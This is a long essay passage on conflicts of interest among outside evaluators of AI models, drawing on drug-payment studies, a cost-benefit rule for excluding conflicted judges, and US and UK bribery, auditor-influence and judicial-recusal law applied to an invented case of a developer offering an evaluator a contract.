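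Later work has partly separated the two explanations. *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2021) followed doctors over time and found that they prescribed more of a company's drug in the months just after a payment. Before the payments, prescribing trends had been no different between paid and unpaid doctors. The rise in sales averaged about 4% over the following year, which Medical Xpress (2020) describes as well below some earlier estimates.

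Some of the correlation does come from which doctors companies choose to pay. Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, examined treatments that guidelines advised against or that offered no extra benefit for their price. One was the use of denosumab, a bone drug, for a type of prostate cancer in which it is not recommended. Patients whose oncologist had recently taken money from the maker, typically about $63, were 17.5 percentage points more likely to receive it. When the researchers compared each oncologist's behaviour in paid and unpaid periods, the gap shrank to 7.4 points. For drugs that boost white blood cells, the gap fell from 5.8 points to a statistically insignificant 0.4.

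Reviews of the wider literature have found similar results. Of 36 American studies that Mitchell and other colleagues had earlier reviewed, 30 found a positive association between payments and prescribing in every analysis and six had mixed results, according to Physician's Weekly (2020). I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (2020) reports that the reviewers suspected causation partly because larger payments went with more prescribing. A more recent review, *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, found a similar pattern for opioids but warns that companies may target doctors who already prescribe heavily.

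Together, these studies make it likely that small payments change what doctors prescribe, though by less than the raw correlations imply. The part of the correlation that reflects selection should still concern anyone who relies on a paid judge. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which companies fund researchers whose views and methods already suit them and then leave them alone. The published record tilts towards the industry even though every researcher is sincere and nobody changes their mind. A developer could do the same by repeatedly inviting the evaluators who worry least. A rule that required proof that someone was swayed would not apply in such a case, because no evaluator would have changed their mind.

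#### The thin evidence on AI

No comparable body of work exists for AI evaluators. The nearest evidence comes from other research on technology companies. In a 2026 study of social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 49% of the papers had at least one author with recent funding, employment or collaboration that counted as a tie to a technology company under the journal's rules. Fewer than half of those papers disclosed it. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This pattern would fit companies steering attention away from their products, but researchers interested in users may also be more inclined to work with companies. The study does not show that any tie altered a finding.

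*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on language technology, but does not judge whether that is a problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates "evaluator capture", in which evaluators depend on revenue from the companies they assess. A simulation can show how such dependence might inflate scores, but its results follow from its assumptions. Applying a figure from medicine or auditing to an AI evaluator is therefore an educated guess. An evaluator may be harder to sway than a prescribing doctor, because her report is public and her reputation depends on it, whereas prescriptions are routine and private. But auditors' reputations also depend on their independence, and the auditors in the experiment still leaned towards the imaginary client.

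### A tie weakens honest reports too

Readers of an evaluation usually cannot check it, so they have to consider how often evaluators in the same position are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and evaluators with no ties to the developer clear 95% of the safe models and 20% of the dangerous ones. They clear 875 models, of which 20, or 2.3%, are dangerous.

Now suppose the evaluators have a tie that gives each model a 10% chance of being cleared regardless of what the test finds. They clear about 888 models, of which 28, or 3.2%, are dangerous. Readers cannot tell which clearances the tie produced, so they should trust all of them a little less. That includes the large majority that the tie did not affect, so an honest evaluator with a tie loses some credibility even if her work is sound.

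This loss matters because developers want outside evaluators largely for their credibility. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that readers may see a company's internal research as less legitimate than independent work, which gives the company a reason to support academics. A developer that weakens its evaluators' independence therefore makes their reports less valuable to itself.

It is less clear how much trust people withdraw. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Fathom in which 56% of Americans would entrust "independent subject matter experts" with developing AI guardrails. That indicates that people prefer independence, but it does not measure how much trust a particular tie destroys. The argument also holds only if the tie has some real chance of influencing the evaluator. If suspicion alone were enough, anyone could disqualify a competent evaluator by spreading a rumour.

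### Late discovery is expensive

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, many of which did not reflect the real risk of the underlying mortgages, and discovered the problem when the housing market collapsed. A rule against letting banks choose their own raters would have been a minor inconvenience compared with the harm from relying on those ratings.

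Bak-Coleman and colleagues give two older examples. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice lung disease in their workers, and Exxon produced accurate forecasts of global warming from the late 1970s. Both kept their findings to themselves, which caused decades of delay. These cases show how much harm late discovery can do, but they are weaker support for conflict-of-interest rules, because the companies were hiding their own research and no outside evaluator had become lenient.

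All three examples are also famous disasters. A conflict rule is a burden every time it applies, including the many times when nothing would have gone wrong, so a fair comparison has to count those cases too.

In AI, late discovery would cause its own problems. If an evaluator's shareholding came to light after 15 reports, readers would have reason to doubt all 15, and somebody would have to repeat the tests or do without them. By then millions of people might be using the models. A developer that had released a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, could not recall the copies.

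### When to exclude a judge

These considerations lead to a simple rule, which is to exclude a judge when

p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the tie will sway the judge into a wrong verdict, H is the harm the wrong verdict would do, and C is the loss from excluding that judge. Proof that the judge was swayed would raise p to 1, but the rule can require exclusion when p is much lower.

Suppose a developer needs an outside evaluator to judge whether a new model's safeguards stop it from helping with cyberattacks. The best candidate holds shares in the developer that she cannot yet sell. Wrongly clearing the model would do $20 million of harm, and there is a 5% chance that the shares would lead her to do so. (The figures are invented, though 5% is a little below the gap between the two groups of auditors in the experiment.) The expected harm is therefore $1 million, so the developer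 should use an equally good evaluator without shares if one is available for an extra $100,000 in fees and delay.

Exclusion would remain the better choice until the chance of her being swayed fell below 0.5%. A rule that required influence to be more likely than not would allow up to $10 million of expected harm in order to save $100,000. Excluding people at a 5% chance does remove 19 who would have judged correctly for every one who would not. That would be unfair as a punishment, but losing one assignment is much less serious than a finding of misconduct, and nobody has a right to evaluate a particular model.

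The answer can change when expertise is scarce. Suppose the only available replacement has never worked on this kind of attack, and is 8 percentage points more likely to clear the model wrongly than the expert would be if she owned no shares. Losing her would then cost 8% of $20 million plus the $100,000, or $1.7 million. It is better to keep her, because the risk from her shares is only $1 million.

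High stakes are a good reason for strict conflict rules when an equally competent replacement exists. In the case where experts are scarce, raising the harm to $200 million would raise the risk from the shares to $10 million and the cost of losing the expert to $16.1 million. Both amounts grow almost in proportion, so the decision to exclude the expert still depends on whether bias or inexperience is more likely to cause the mistake.

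Another option is to keep the conflicted expert and have people with no financial interest in the outcome review the work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published through the think tank RAND, was written partly by experts with financial or institutional interests in its recommendations. RAND fully disclosed those conflicts to peer reviewers who had no financial interest in the outcome, and asked them to check whether the methods could have favoured the conflicted parties and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. In the cyberattack case, suppose a similar review costs $150,000 and cuts the chance of a swayed verdict from 5% to 2%. The total cost is then $550,000, which is less than either keeping the expert without a review or replacing her with the novice. If the equally good evaluator were available for $100,000, replacing her with that evaluator would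 still be cheapest.

A shortage of competent evaluators is a real constraint in AI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes an evaluation field concentrated in well-resourced places. Even when a competent replacement is available, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that rotating evaluators reduces continuity and that each new one has to learn the developer's systems.

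The rule is hard to use because nobody knows p precisely. The conflicted judge is poorly placed to estimate it, given how much the agents in the negotiation experiment underestimated their own bias. The developer is equally poorly placed to estimate C, because it gains by exaggerating how hard a friendly evaluator would be to replace. Someone else should make both estimates and record them before the results are known.

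Strictly, p should be the judge's chance of being swayed minus the replacement's, so it is zero when both depend equally on the developer for access.

### Objections to conflict rules

Kenneth Rothman, an epidemiologist, attacked the whole approach in a 1993 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, calling it "the new McCarthyism in science". He argued that readers should judge work on its merits, and that pointing to the author's ties is an ad hominem fallacy. It would be a fallacy to conclude that a report is wrong because its author owns shares, but conflict rules don't depend on that conclusion. They usually apply before a report exists, when the only question is whom to ask for one.

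Rothman's point is stronger when readers can check the work themselves. Nobody needs to know who paid for a mathematical proof that a computer can verify line by line. Readers can seldom check an AI evaluation this way. They have less reason to care about evaluators' ties to the developer if the evaluators publish their test materials, so that others can repeat the tests once the model is public.

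Another common complaint is that money is only one source of bias. Evaluators also have careers, friendships and strong opinions about AI, and a rule that covers only payments may give the false impression that everyone who receives none is neutral. The experiments partly support this complaint, because agents leaned towards their own side even on a flat fee. Removing financial incentives would therefore not have made them impartial. Kalkar and colleagues list political and ideological conflicts among the problems that still need research.

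Even so, there are practical reasons to start with money. Payments from a developer nearly always give evaluators a reason to favour it, whereas evaluators' opinions vary and may partly offset each other (though not if evaluators and developers mostly share the same outlook). An organisation can also find evaluators who own no shares, while all evaluators have beliefs. The bias that remains from those beliefs doesn't justify adding a financial one. If a commitment is strong enough to make an evaluator's verdict predictable, the same comparison of risk and cost applies to it.

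The most practical worry is that suspicion drives out competent people. Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist, argued in a 2015 series for the *New England Journal of Medicine* that hostility to industry ties went further than the evidence justified and could discourage valuable collaboration. Mitchell and colleagues report that surveys consistently find physicians believe their dealings with industry benefit patients, especially by spreading knowledge of new treatments. Carey and colleagues, however, found that payments made little difference to the quality of the drugs doctors prescribed. The claimed benefit is more plausible for AI, at least when the developer is providing access, because an evaluator learns far more from a model's internal records than a doctor learns from a meal paid for by a drug company.

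The social media data also give some support to the worry about losing competent people. Only 21% of authors had a tie to industry, but almost everyone with six or more papers in the leading journals had one. A ban on ties would have removed the field's most prominent researchers. The decision rule accounts for a shortage of replacements by raising C, but it takes the shortage as given. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which industry funding helps researchers publish and win promotion, so people with ties become the leading experts partly because of those ties. A developer that has hired or funded most of the specialists in a subject can truthfully say that no independent specialist is available. It may still be right to keep a conflicted expert that year and have the developer pay for the second reviewer.

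## Tests that look for an exchange or an intent to influence

American and British bribery laws don't require prosecutors to prove that a bribe worked, and the rules that protect company auditors from pressure don't require proof that the pressure worked. A prosecutor or regulator usually has to show that somebody proposed an exchange or meant to influence the person making the judgment. Intent is hard to prove too, and many of the benefits that AI developers give their evaluators, auditors and safety-board members involve no such intent.

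An invented case shows how each test works. A nonprofit evaluator is a week from publishing its report on a developer's new model. A vice-president of the developer emails the nonprofit's director to offer a $2 million contract for two years of research on a different subject. The email doesn't mention the report. The director accepts, and the report finds the model's safeguards adequate. Another team later repeats the evaluation and reaches the same conclusion.

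### Federal bribery law, element by element

Section 201 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Bribery of public officials and witnesses*, makes it a crime to corruptly give, offer or promise anything of value to a public official with intent to influence an official act. It is also a crime for an official to corruptly seek, accept or agree to accept anything of value in return for being influenced. Neither crime depends on what the official later decides.

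The giver completes the crime by making the offer, even if the official refuses it. "Anything of value" is broad enough to include a research contract. The statute also covers a promise to an official to pay another person or entity, which matters here because the $2 million would go to the nonprofit and not to its director.

An "official act" is any decision or action on a matter that is pending or could come before the official. The official doesn't need the authority to make the final decision, according to *Particular Elements*, part of the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors. A bribery law can apply even if the recipient is unable to deliver anything. In *State v. O'Donnell*, the New Jersey Supreme Court held that the state's bribery statute covers a candidate who takes cash for a promise and then loses the election.

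"Corruptly" is the hardest element to prove. In *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers of California* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that bribery requires a quid pro quo: the giver or the recipient must specifically intend to trade the benefit for an official act. But prosecutors don't have to match every payment to a particular act. In *United States v. Silver* (2020), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, cited earlier rulings that a series of benefits can be a bribe if the giver intends them as an exchange for official action.

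#### The inspector who may have been right

The closest precedent for a paid evaluator is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Alfisi* (2002), in which a wholesaler's employee at a New York produce market paid a government inspector $50 in cash per inspection. The inspector recorded the percentage of defects in each load, and a higher figure let the wholesaler renegotiate the price downwards.

Mark Alfisi, the employee, argued that he had paid only to get accurate inspections from an official who was extorting him. Three produce brokers gave evidence that some of the inspections were accurate, and the inspector could not say at trial which certificates he had falsified. The jury convicted Alfisi anyway, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. It held that paying an official to influence an official act is bribery even if the payer wants only an honest result.

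The court's reasoning applies well to AI evaluation. When a job calls for judgment or discretion, it is often impossible to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular judgment was wrong, so a law that required such proof would let many guilty people go free. The court compared Alfisi to a litigant who pays a judge for a favourable decision that turns out to be legally correct. In 1939 the same court's former chief judge, Martin Manton, had argued that the decisions he sold were correct, and the court held that this was no defence.

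Judge Sack dissented, arguing that a person acts corruptly only by paying an official to do something the official should not do, or not to do something the official should. His objection is reasonable, since someone who pays an extortionist for honest work seems less guilty than someone who pays for a lie. But even his test depends on what the payer wanted, so prosecutors would not have to prove that the official's judgment changed. In *United States v. Seng* (2019), the Second Circuit still followed the majority's rule.

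The vice-president's email would therefore be a bribe if the nonprofit's director were a federal official and the vice-president meant the contract to buy a favourable report. The second team's matching result would not be a defence. But a jury would probably acquit without further evidence of an exchange, such as a message to a colleague about "getting the report over the line".

### Rewards and goodwill

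Federal law also bans "gratuities", which are benefits given "for or because of" an official act, even if no one intended to influence the official. The Supreme Court explained in *Sun-Diamond* that a gratuity may simply reward something the official has already done or had already decided to do. The maximum sentence is two years, compared with 15 for bribery.

*Sun-Diamond* also set the limits of this offence. A trade association of fruit and nut growers had given Mike Espy, then Secretary of Agriculture, about $5,900 worth of gifts, including tennis tickets, luggage and meals. At the time it wanted favourable decisions from him on marketing grants and a pesticide, but the indictment did not connect the gifts to either matter. The trial judge told jurors that it was enough if the association had given Espy the gifts because of his position. They convicted the association, and it was fined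 $400,000.

The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must connect a gratuity to a specific official act. Otherwise, it reasoned, it would be a crime for a championship team to give the president a replica jersey, or for a school principal to give the Secretary of Education a baseball cap. Under this ruling, the gratuity ban doesn't cover gifts meant to build what the Court called "a reservoir of goodwill". The Court noted that Congress has written broader bans when it wanted to, such as the law against giving a bank examiner any loan or gratuity, whatever its purpose.

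In the invented case, the contract can easily be connected to an act, the report due in a week. If the developer had made the same offer when no report was pending, because the nonprofit is an influential evaluator, the gratuity law would not apply even if the recipient were a federal official.

In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court considered rewards given to officials after they have acted. The city of Portage, Indiana, bought five rubbish trucks from a local company for about $1.1 million. The next year the company paid the mayor, James Snyder, $13,000. Prosecutors called it a reward for the contracts, while Snyder called it a consulting fee. A jury convicted him under section 666 of title 18, which covers state and local officials.

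The Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. It held that section 666 covers bribes but not rewards that nobody had agreed on before the official acted. The test depends on when the reward was agreed, not when it was paid. An official who agrees to a reward in March, acts in April and gets paid in May has taken a bribe. If the official first hears of the money in May, the payment is not a bribe, though other laws may still forbid it.

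The majority also said that Congress included the word "rewarded" in section 666 partly to rule out the defence that an official who took a bribe would have made the same decision without it.

### Which private assessors fall outside these laws

Section 201 protects the decisions of federal officers and employees, people acting for the federal government in an official function, and jurors. That definition might cover an evaluator that tests a model on behalf of a federal agency, but it does not cover company directors or evaluators hired by developers. The auditors hired under September's White House accord will also fall outside it because they will work for the companies. Recognition by California would not by itself make an independent verification organization's staff federal officials.

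Section 201 covers private experts when they testify. It is a crime to pay a witness in order to influence their sworn testimony in court or before a congressional committee, so the statute would apply to an evaluator describing a model under oath to a Senate committee. It allows expert witnesses a reasonable fee for preparing and giving an opinion, and AI evaluators would need roughly the same distinction between a flat fee and a bribe.

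Section 666, *Theft or bribery concerning programs receiving Federal funds* (2018), reaches further. It applies to the staff, directors and representatives of any organisation, public or private, that receives more than $10,000 a year in federal grants or other assistance. If the nonprofit has a federal research grant of that size, its director could commit the offence by corruptly accepting something of value, intending it to influence or reward the nonprofit's work. (The business concerned must be worth at least $5,000.)

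The statute exempts genuine fees paid in the usual course of business, so a research contract at a normal price, for work the developer really wants, might be exempt. The statute's protection of an AI evaluation also depends, oddly, on whether the evaluator has an unrelated federal grant.

### Commercial bribery

Many American states have laws against commercial bribery, which is bribery of people in private jobs, and some of these laws fit evaluators well. The New Jersey Statutes' *Commercial Bribery and Breach of Duty to Act Disinterestedly* covers accountants, appraisers, arbitrators and company directors who take a benefit in return for knowingly violating a duty of fidelity. A separate clause covers anyone who "holds himself out to the public" as being in the business of disinterested appraisal or criticism of commodities, real properties or services. It is a crime for such a person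 to solicit, accept or agree to accept any benefit to influence the appraisal, and a crime for anyone to offer it.

Access to an AI model is plausibly a service, and an evaluator that advertises its independence plausibly holds itself out as disinterested. But a nonprofit could argue that it isn't in the "business" of appraisal. If the clause applied and the developer had offered the contract to influence the report, this would be a crime even if the report was accurate. The $2 million would make it a crime of the second degree, which starts at $75,000.

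The wording comes from the Model Penal Code, a template that states have adapted for their criminal laws, according to the source notes to Guam's *Bribery for Violation of Duty; Defined and Punished*. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Commercial bribery and breach of duty to act disinterestedly*, the benefit must be "to alter, modify, or change" the appraisal. Suppose the vice-president had already seen a favourable draft and offered the contract to keep it favourable. New Jersey's word "influence" seems to cover that, but in Colorado the defence could argue that nobody wanted anything changed. However, an evaluator who accepted money in Colorado to soften a report would have committed the crime even if they then published the original version.

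Other clauses depend on what the recipient's employer knew or agreed to. The Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Commercial bribery and breach of duty to act disinterestedly* (2023) covers employees who take a benefit "without the consent" of their employer, and has a separate offence for people who hold themselves out as disinterested. California's commercial bribery law, in FindLaw's January 2026 text, applies to employees who act without their employer's knowledge or consent. The California Penal Code's *Section 641.3* (2023) exempts amounts of $250 or less.

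A casino's finance chief and the insurance broker accused of paying him argued on appeal that there was too little evidence of "corrupt" conduct (Justice McKinster, 2015). In this statute, "corrupt" means having a specific intent to injure or defraud someone, in that case the casino.

Section 641.3 would be little use in the invented case, although several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California. Laws of this kind protect employers from disloyal staff, but the nonprofit knows about the contract, because its director signed it, and it receives the money. An evaluator's report that is too lenient harms its readers and may benefit the evaluating organisation.

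### The UK Bribery Act

British law puts less weight on who employs the person making the judgement, because the UK Parliament's *Bribery Act 2010* (2010) applies the same general offences to public and private work. The work must be a "relevant function or activity", a category that includes public functions and anything connected with a business, trade or profession. The person doing it must also be expected to act in good faith or impartially, or be in a position of trust. An AI evaluator, an auditor and a company director each seem to meet at least one of those conditions.

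The next test under the Act is "improper performance", defined as a breach of the relevant expectation, such as impartiality. Failing to do the work at all can also count. The standard is what a reasonable person in the UK would expect. Local custom is irrelevant unless written local law permits or requires the conduct, as the law firm Willkie explains. A developer could not defend the contract by showing that AI companies routinely make such offers.

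A person can commit the offence of bribing someone in two ways:

- by offering, promising or giving an advantage with the intention of inducing improper performance or rewarding it
- by offering, promising or giving an advantage while knowing or believing that accepting it would itself be improper performance.

For the first, prosecutors would have to prove that the vice-president wanted the evaluator to depart from impartiality, but not that the evaluator did. It also makes no difference that the money goes to the nonprofit rather than to the staff who write the report, because Parliament provided that the person who gets the advantage need not be the one who performs the function.

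The second applies even if nobody wants a softer report. A reasonable person might well expect an impartial evaluator to refuse a $2 million contract from a developer a week before publishing a report on its model. If so, accepting the contract is itself the breach, and the vice-president is guilty if he knew or believed that it would be. A written policy would make this much easier to prove. If the evaluator had published a rule against negotiating new work with a developer during an assessment, and the vice-president had read it, he would find it hard to claim he thought the offer was acceptable.

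The official notes to the *Bribery Act 2010* leave the meaning of "financial or other advantage" to the common sense of whoever decides the facts, so free computing credit or early access to a model could count. Under the Act, a function can be relevant even if it has no connection with the UK and is performed abroad. A prosecution would still require the offence or the offender to have some connection with the UK, and a contract between two California organisations may not provide one.

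### Attempts to influence a company's auditor

The American rule that comes closest to defining improper influence over an assessor protects financial auditors. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 303 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, to write rules against improperly influencing auditors. The SEC adopted Rule 13b2-2(b) and explained it in *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003).

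The rule forbids a company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing the auditor. It applies if the person knew or should have known that the action, "if successful", could make the company's accounts materially misleading. The SEC stated that the rule covers attempts that did not affect the audit. A finance director who tries to pressure the auditor can therefore break the rule even if the auditor does not give in and the accounts are accurate.

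The SEC gave examples of conduct that could qualify, such as bribes and other financial incentives, "including offering future employment or contracts for non-audit services", as well as misleading legal analysis, blackmail and physical threats. It also listed threatening to cancel the auditor's contracts, or trying to have a partner removed from the audit, over an accounting disagreement. Some commenters on the draft wanted the SEC to drop job offers from the list because the law already required a one-year cooling-off period before certain senior posts. The SEC refused, because a job or contract can comply with the auditor independence rules and still give the auditor an incentive to be lenient with the company.

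The contract in the invented case looks much like the SEC's example of non-audit work. But the commission acknowledged that companies have many legitimate reasons to award such contracts, and that awarding one does not by itself break the rule. The award breaks the rule when it becomes "the consideration used" to influence the auditor improperly. The vice-president would therefore have to be using the contract as an incentive. If regulators established that, they would only need to show that he should have known the likely effect on the report.

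That second part is easier to prove than what Congress's wording required, which was that the person acted "for the purpose of" making accounts misleading. The SEC gave the example of an officer who has embezzled money and forces the auditor to skip some checks. His purpose is to hide the theft, and he may not care whether the accounts mislead investors, but he should know that they could. Similarly, a vice-president might offer an evaluator a contract just to hit a launch date, without considering whether the public would be misled about the model.

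The rule also applies before an engagement, if a company offers to hire an auditor on condition that the auditor approves improper accounts, and after one, if the auditor is considering whether to withdraw an old report. The SEC also agreed that undue time pressure and late delivery of information, both of which AI evaluators have complained about, could amount to improper influence in some circumstances.

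The rule covers only accountants who audit or review a company's financial statements. No equivalent rule protects auditors who check an AI developer's safety controls, even if the same accounting firm does both jobs. An AI version could keep most of the wording and replace "financial statements materially misleading" with "safety report materially misleading".

Critics worried that the rule would discourage honest argument between companies and auditors. The commission replied that it did not intend to punish reasonable mistakes or people who "actively debate accounting or auditing issues". It also noted that investors cannot sue under the rule, which made the lower standard of proof easier to justify. An AI version would need similar protection for developers who dispute a finding on the evidence.

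### The accountants' code and perceived intent

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics that many national accounting bodies use as the basis for their own. In this code, an "inducement" is anything used to influence someone's behaviour, and it can be innocent. Section 250 covers inducements for accountants who work in businesses, and IESBA's *Overview of Code 2025 Volume 1* (2025) lists section 340 as the equivalent for accountants in public practice, including auditors.

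Accountants must first obey any law that bans the inducement. If no law does, they apply what IESBA's *Revisions to the Code Pertaining to the Offering and Accepting of Inducements* calls an "intent test". They may not offer or accept an inducement if someone intends it to influence behaviour improperly, or if they think a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that someone has that intent. Bloomberg Tax's *International Ethics & Independence Body Revises Standards for Inducements* explains that even a trivial inducement is prohibited if the intent is improper, because accepting it is a breach of integrity.

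*Exploring The IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants, gives the example of a distillery whose chief financial officer has hired an accounting firm for tax services. The officer is considering offering the firm's team tickets to a customer event, with a bottle of limited-release whisky included. The guide advises accountants to consider, among other things, the roles and positions of the people involved. Tickets offered only to the person whose approval the distillery needs that week would look more like an attempt to influence than tickets offered to every customer.

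The code therefore covers offers that a prosecutor could not pursue. The nonprofit's director can't know the vice-president's intent, but can consider how a $2 million offer in the last week of an assessment would look to someone who knew the facts. That person would still be judging the giver's purpose. The SEC's general standard for auditor independence, by contrast, concerns whether a reasonable investor would think the auditor capable of impartial judgment. An outsider could be sure that the vice-president did not intend to influence the assessment and still doubt that the evaluator would be impartial.

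If there is no actual or apparent intent to influence, accountants apply the code's general framework, under which they identify threats to their objectivity and reduce them to an acceptable level. When the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, commented on the draft, it noted that this framework did not mention inducements. It proposed banning even well-meant inducements unless an informed third party would consider them trivial and inconsequential, but IESBA kept the framework. Under the FRC's proposal, the nonprofit would have had to turn down the contract, and no one would have had to determine the vice-president's intent.

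#### How much the timing proves

Timing is often the best evidence of intent, but people tend to overestimate how much it proves. Suppose developers offer evaluators 1,000 research contracts, 50 of them meant to influence a report. All 50 arrive in the week before a report, when they would have the most influence. The other 950 are innocent and arrive at random times. If each evaluator publishes four reports a year, about 4 weeks in 52 come just before a report, so around 73 innocent offers also arrive in those weeks, more than the 50 meant to influence a report.

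Of the 123 offers that arrive the week before a report, 50 are attempts to influence it, so the timing raises the probability that an offer is such an attempt from 5% to 41%. These figures are invented, and a different starting share of improper offers would change the result considerably. A 41% probability is far too low for a criminal conviction, and a careful third party applying the accountants' code might also hesitate to call the offer improper, but it is ample reason for the nonprofit not to sign that week.

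### What these tests miss

Gratitude can affect someone's judgment without any bargain, as it did in Malmendier and Schmidt's gift experiment. If the giver hopes for this, a test of intent could catch the gift. But a developer may give an evaluator free computing for a good reason, such as supporting research that everyone wants done, and the evaluator may be just as grateful. Neither test would catch that gift, because nobody proposed an exchange or intended to influence anything.

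An evaluator's hope of future favour is even harder for these tests to cover. Suppose a developer has given a research contract to each of the last three evaluators who published favourable reports, a month after publication. It never promised them anything. The fourth evaluator can see the pattern and hope for a contract without being offered one. Under the reasoning in *Snyder*, each of the earlier contracts would be a reward rather than a bribe, and an evaluator who merely hopes for one has not solicited, accepted or agreed to accept anything. A regulator could try to prove that the developer meant the contracts as a signal, but it would need evidence that someone there had thought of them that way.

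Evaluators can come to depend on a developer without anyone planning it. They worry about whether the developer will give them access again, and they would worry even if everyone at the company were scrupulous. The SEC's rule would cover a threat to cut off an auditor who objects, but not the auditor's own knowledge that the company could do so.

In a large company, it can also be hard to tell who intended to influence the evaluator. The vice-president who offers the contract may not know that a report is due, while a colleague who does know encourages him to send the email before Friday. A "should have known" standard helps because a developer could easily require staff to check for pending reports before offering work to an evaluator, and a developer without such a check would have a weaker excuse for not knowing.

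There is good reason to keep intent in the test, because it separates ordinary business from an attempt to buy a report. The developer may need the research, and with so few evaluators to choose from, the best candidate for the contract will often be someone who is assessing the company or soon will be. The Supreme Court's worry about criminalizing gifts such as baseball caps and gift cards is also a good reason to keep criminal law narrow, since people facing prison should know in advance what is forbidden.

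That worry matters much less when an evaluator would only lose a contract or hand a report to a colleague. Nobody needs to prove what the vice-president intended before asking the nonprofit to choose between the research and the assessment. Postponing the contract until after publication would fix the timing but leave most of the problem, because the director would know during the last week of the assessment that $2 million was coming.

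## Tests that ask what an informed outsider would think

An outsider who learned that a nonprofit had accepted $2 million from a developer a week before reporting on its model would probably doubt the report, whatever the vice-president meant by the offer. Courts, arbitration bodies and audit regulators use that reaction as a test. They ask whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt the impartiality of the judge, arbitrator or auditor, so nobody has to prove a motive or a changed verdict. The answer depends heavily on who this person is and how much they know.

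### Judges

In the 1920s the mayor of an Ohio village also tried people accused of possessing alcohol. He received about $12 a case from the fines on top of his salary, but only when he convicted. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court held that this violated the defendant's right to due process. It accepted that some mayors would not let $12 affect their judgment. The Court asked whether the arrangement would tempt "the average man as a judge" not to hold the balance "nice, clear and true" (quoted in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co*, 2009, on Justia).

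The test in *Tumey* is how strongly a typical judge would feel the temptation. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 455(a), instead requires federal judges to withdraw from any case in which their "impartiality might reasonably be questioned". In *Liljeberg v. Health Services Acquisition Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court applied the statute to a judge who had forgotten that he was a trustee of a university with a stake in the dispute. Although he could hardly have favoured an interest he didn't remember, the Court agreed that the judgment should not stand, because people who learned of the trusteeship might reasonably suspect that he had known about it all along.

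*Caperton v. Massey* (2009) involved much more money. A West Virginia jury had ordered the coal company A. T. Massey to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his companies. Before the appeal, Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help the lawyer Brent Benjamin win a seat on the court that would hear it. Only $1,000 went to Benjamin's campaign committee. Almost $2.5 million went to a group that opposed the sitting judge, and the rest paid for letters and advertisements. Benjamin won with 53.3% of the vote, refused three times to withdraw from the case, and twice joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the verdict.

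In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Justice Brent Benjamin of West Virginia's highest court should have withdrawn from Massey's appeal. Nobody alleged that he had made a bargain with Don Blankenship, Massey's chief executive, and the Court didn't question Benjamin's statement that he had found no evidence of his own bias. But judges can misread their own motives, and nobody else can check their self-assessment. The Court relied instead on facts that anyone could see. Blankenship had spent more to get Benjamin elected than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined, at a time when Blankenship could foresee that the winner would hear his company's appeal.

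English courts take the wording of their test from *Porter v Magill* (2001), in which the person accused of bias was an auditor, John Magill. He had investigated whether Westminster City Council sold homes to gain votes, and announced his provisional findings at a press conference. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, asked whether a "fair-minded and informed observer" who had considered the facts would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias. It decided that the observer would not, although the press conference was an error of judgment. This remains the test, according to the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court.

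### Arbitrators

An arbitrator is a private judge whom the parties to a dispute choose and pay, so the job is more like an AI evaluator's. In *Commonwealth Coatings Corp. v. Continental Casualty Co.* (1968), a painting subcontractor lost an arbitration and then discovered that the supposedly neutral arbitrator, an engineering consultant, had earned about $12,000 from the main contractor over four or five years, partly for work on the projects in dispute. Nobody accused him of actual bias, but the US Supreme Court set the award aside and said that arbitrators must disclose any dealings that might create an impression of possible bias.

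Justice White agreed, but wrote that a business tie should not automatically exclude arbitrators if both sides know about it in advance or if it is trivial. He reasoned that arbitrators are useful because they come from the business world. The same argument applies to AI evaluators with past ties to developers.

*Halliburton v Chubb* (2020) arose from the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster. While deciding Halliburton's claim against its insurer, Chubb, the arbitrator Kenneth Rokison accepted two more appointments in disputes over the same accident, one of them from Chubb, without telling Halliburton. The UK Supreme Court held that arbitrators have a legal duty to disclose such appointments when they might raise justifiable doubts, and that the duty of impartiality is the same whether one party or an independent body chose the arbitrator. But it let Rokison stay. The Court of Appeal had reasoned,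 according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Halliburton Company (Appellant) v Chubb Bermuda Insurance Ltd*, that his omission was accidental and that a fair-minded observer would not infer bias from it.

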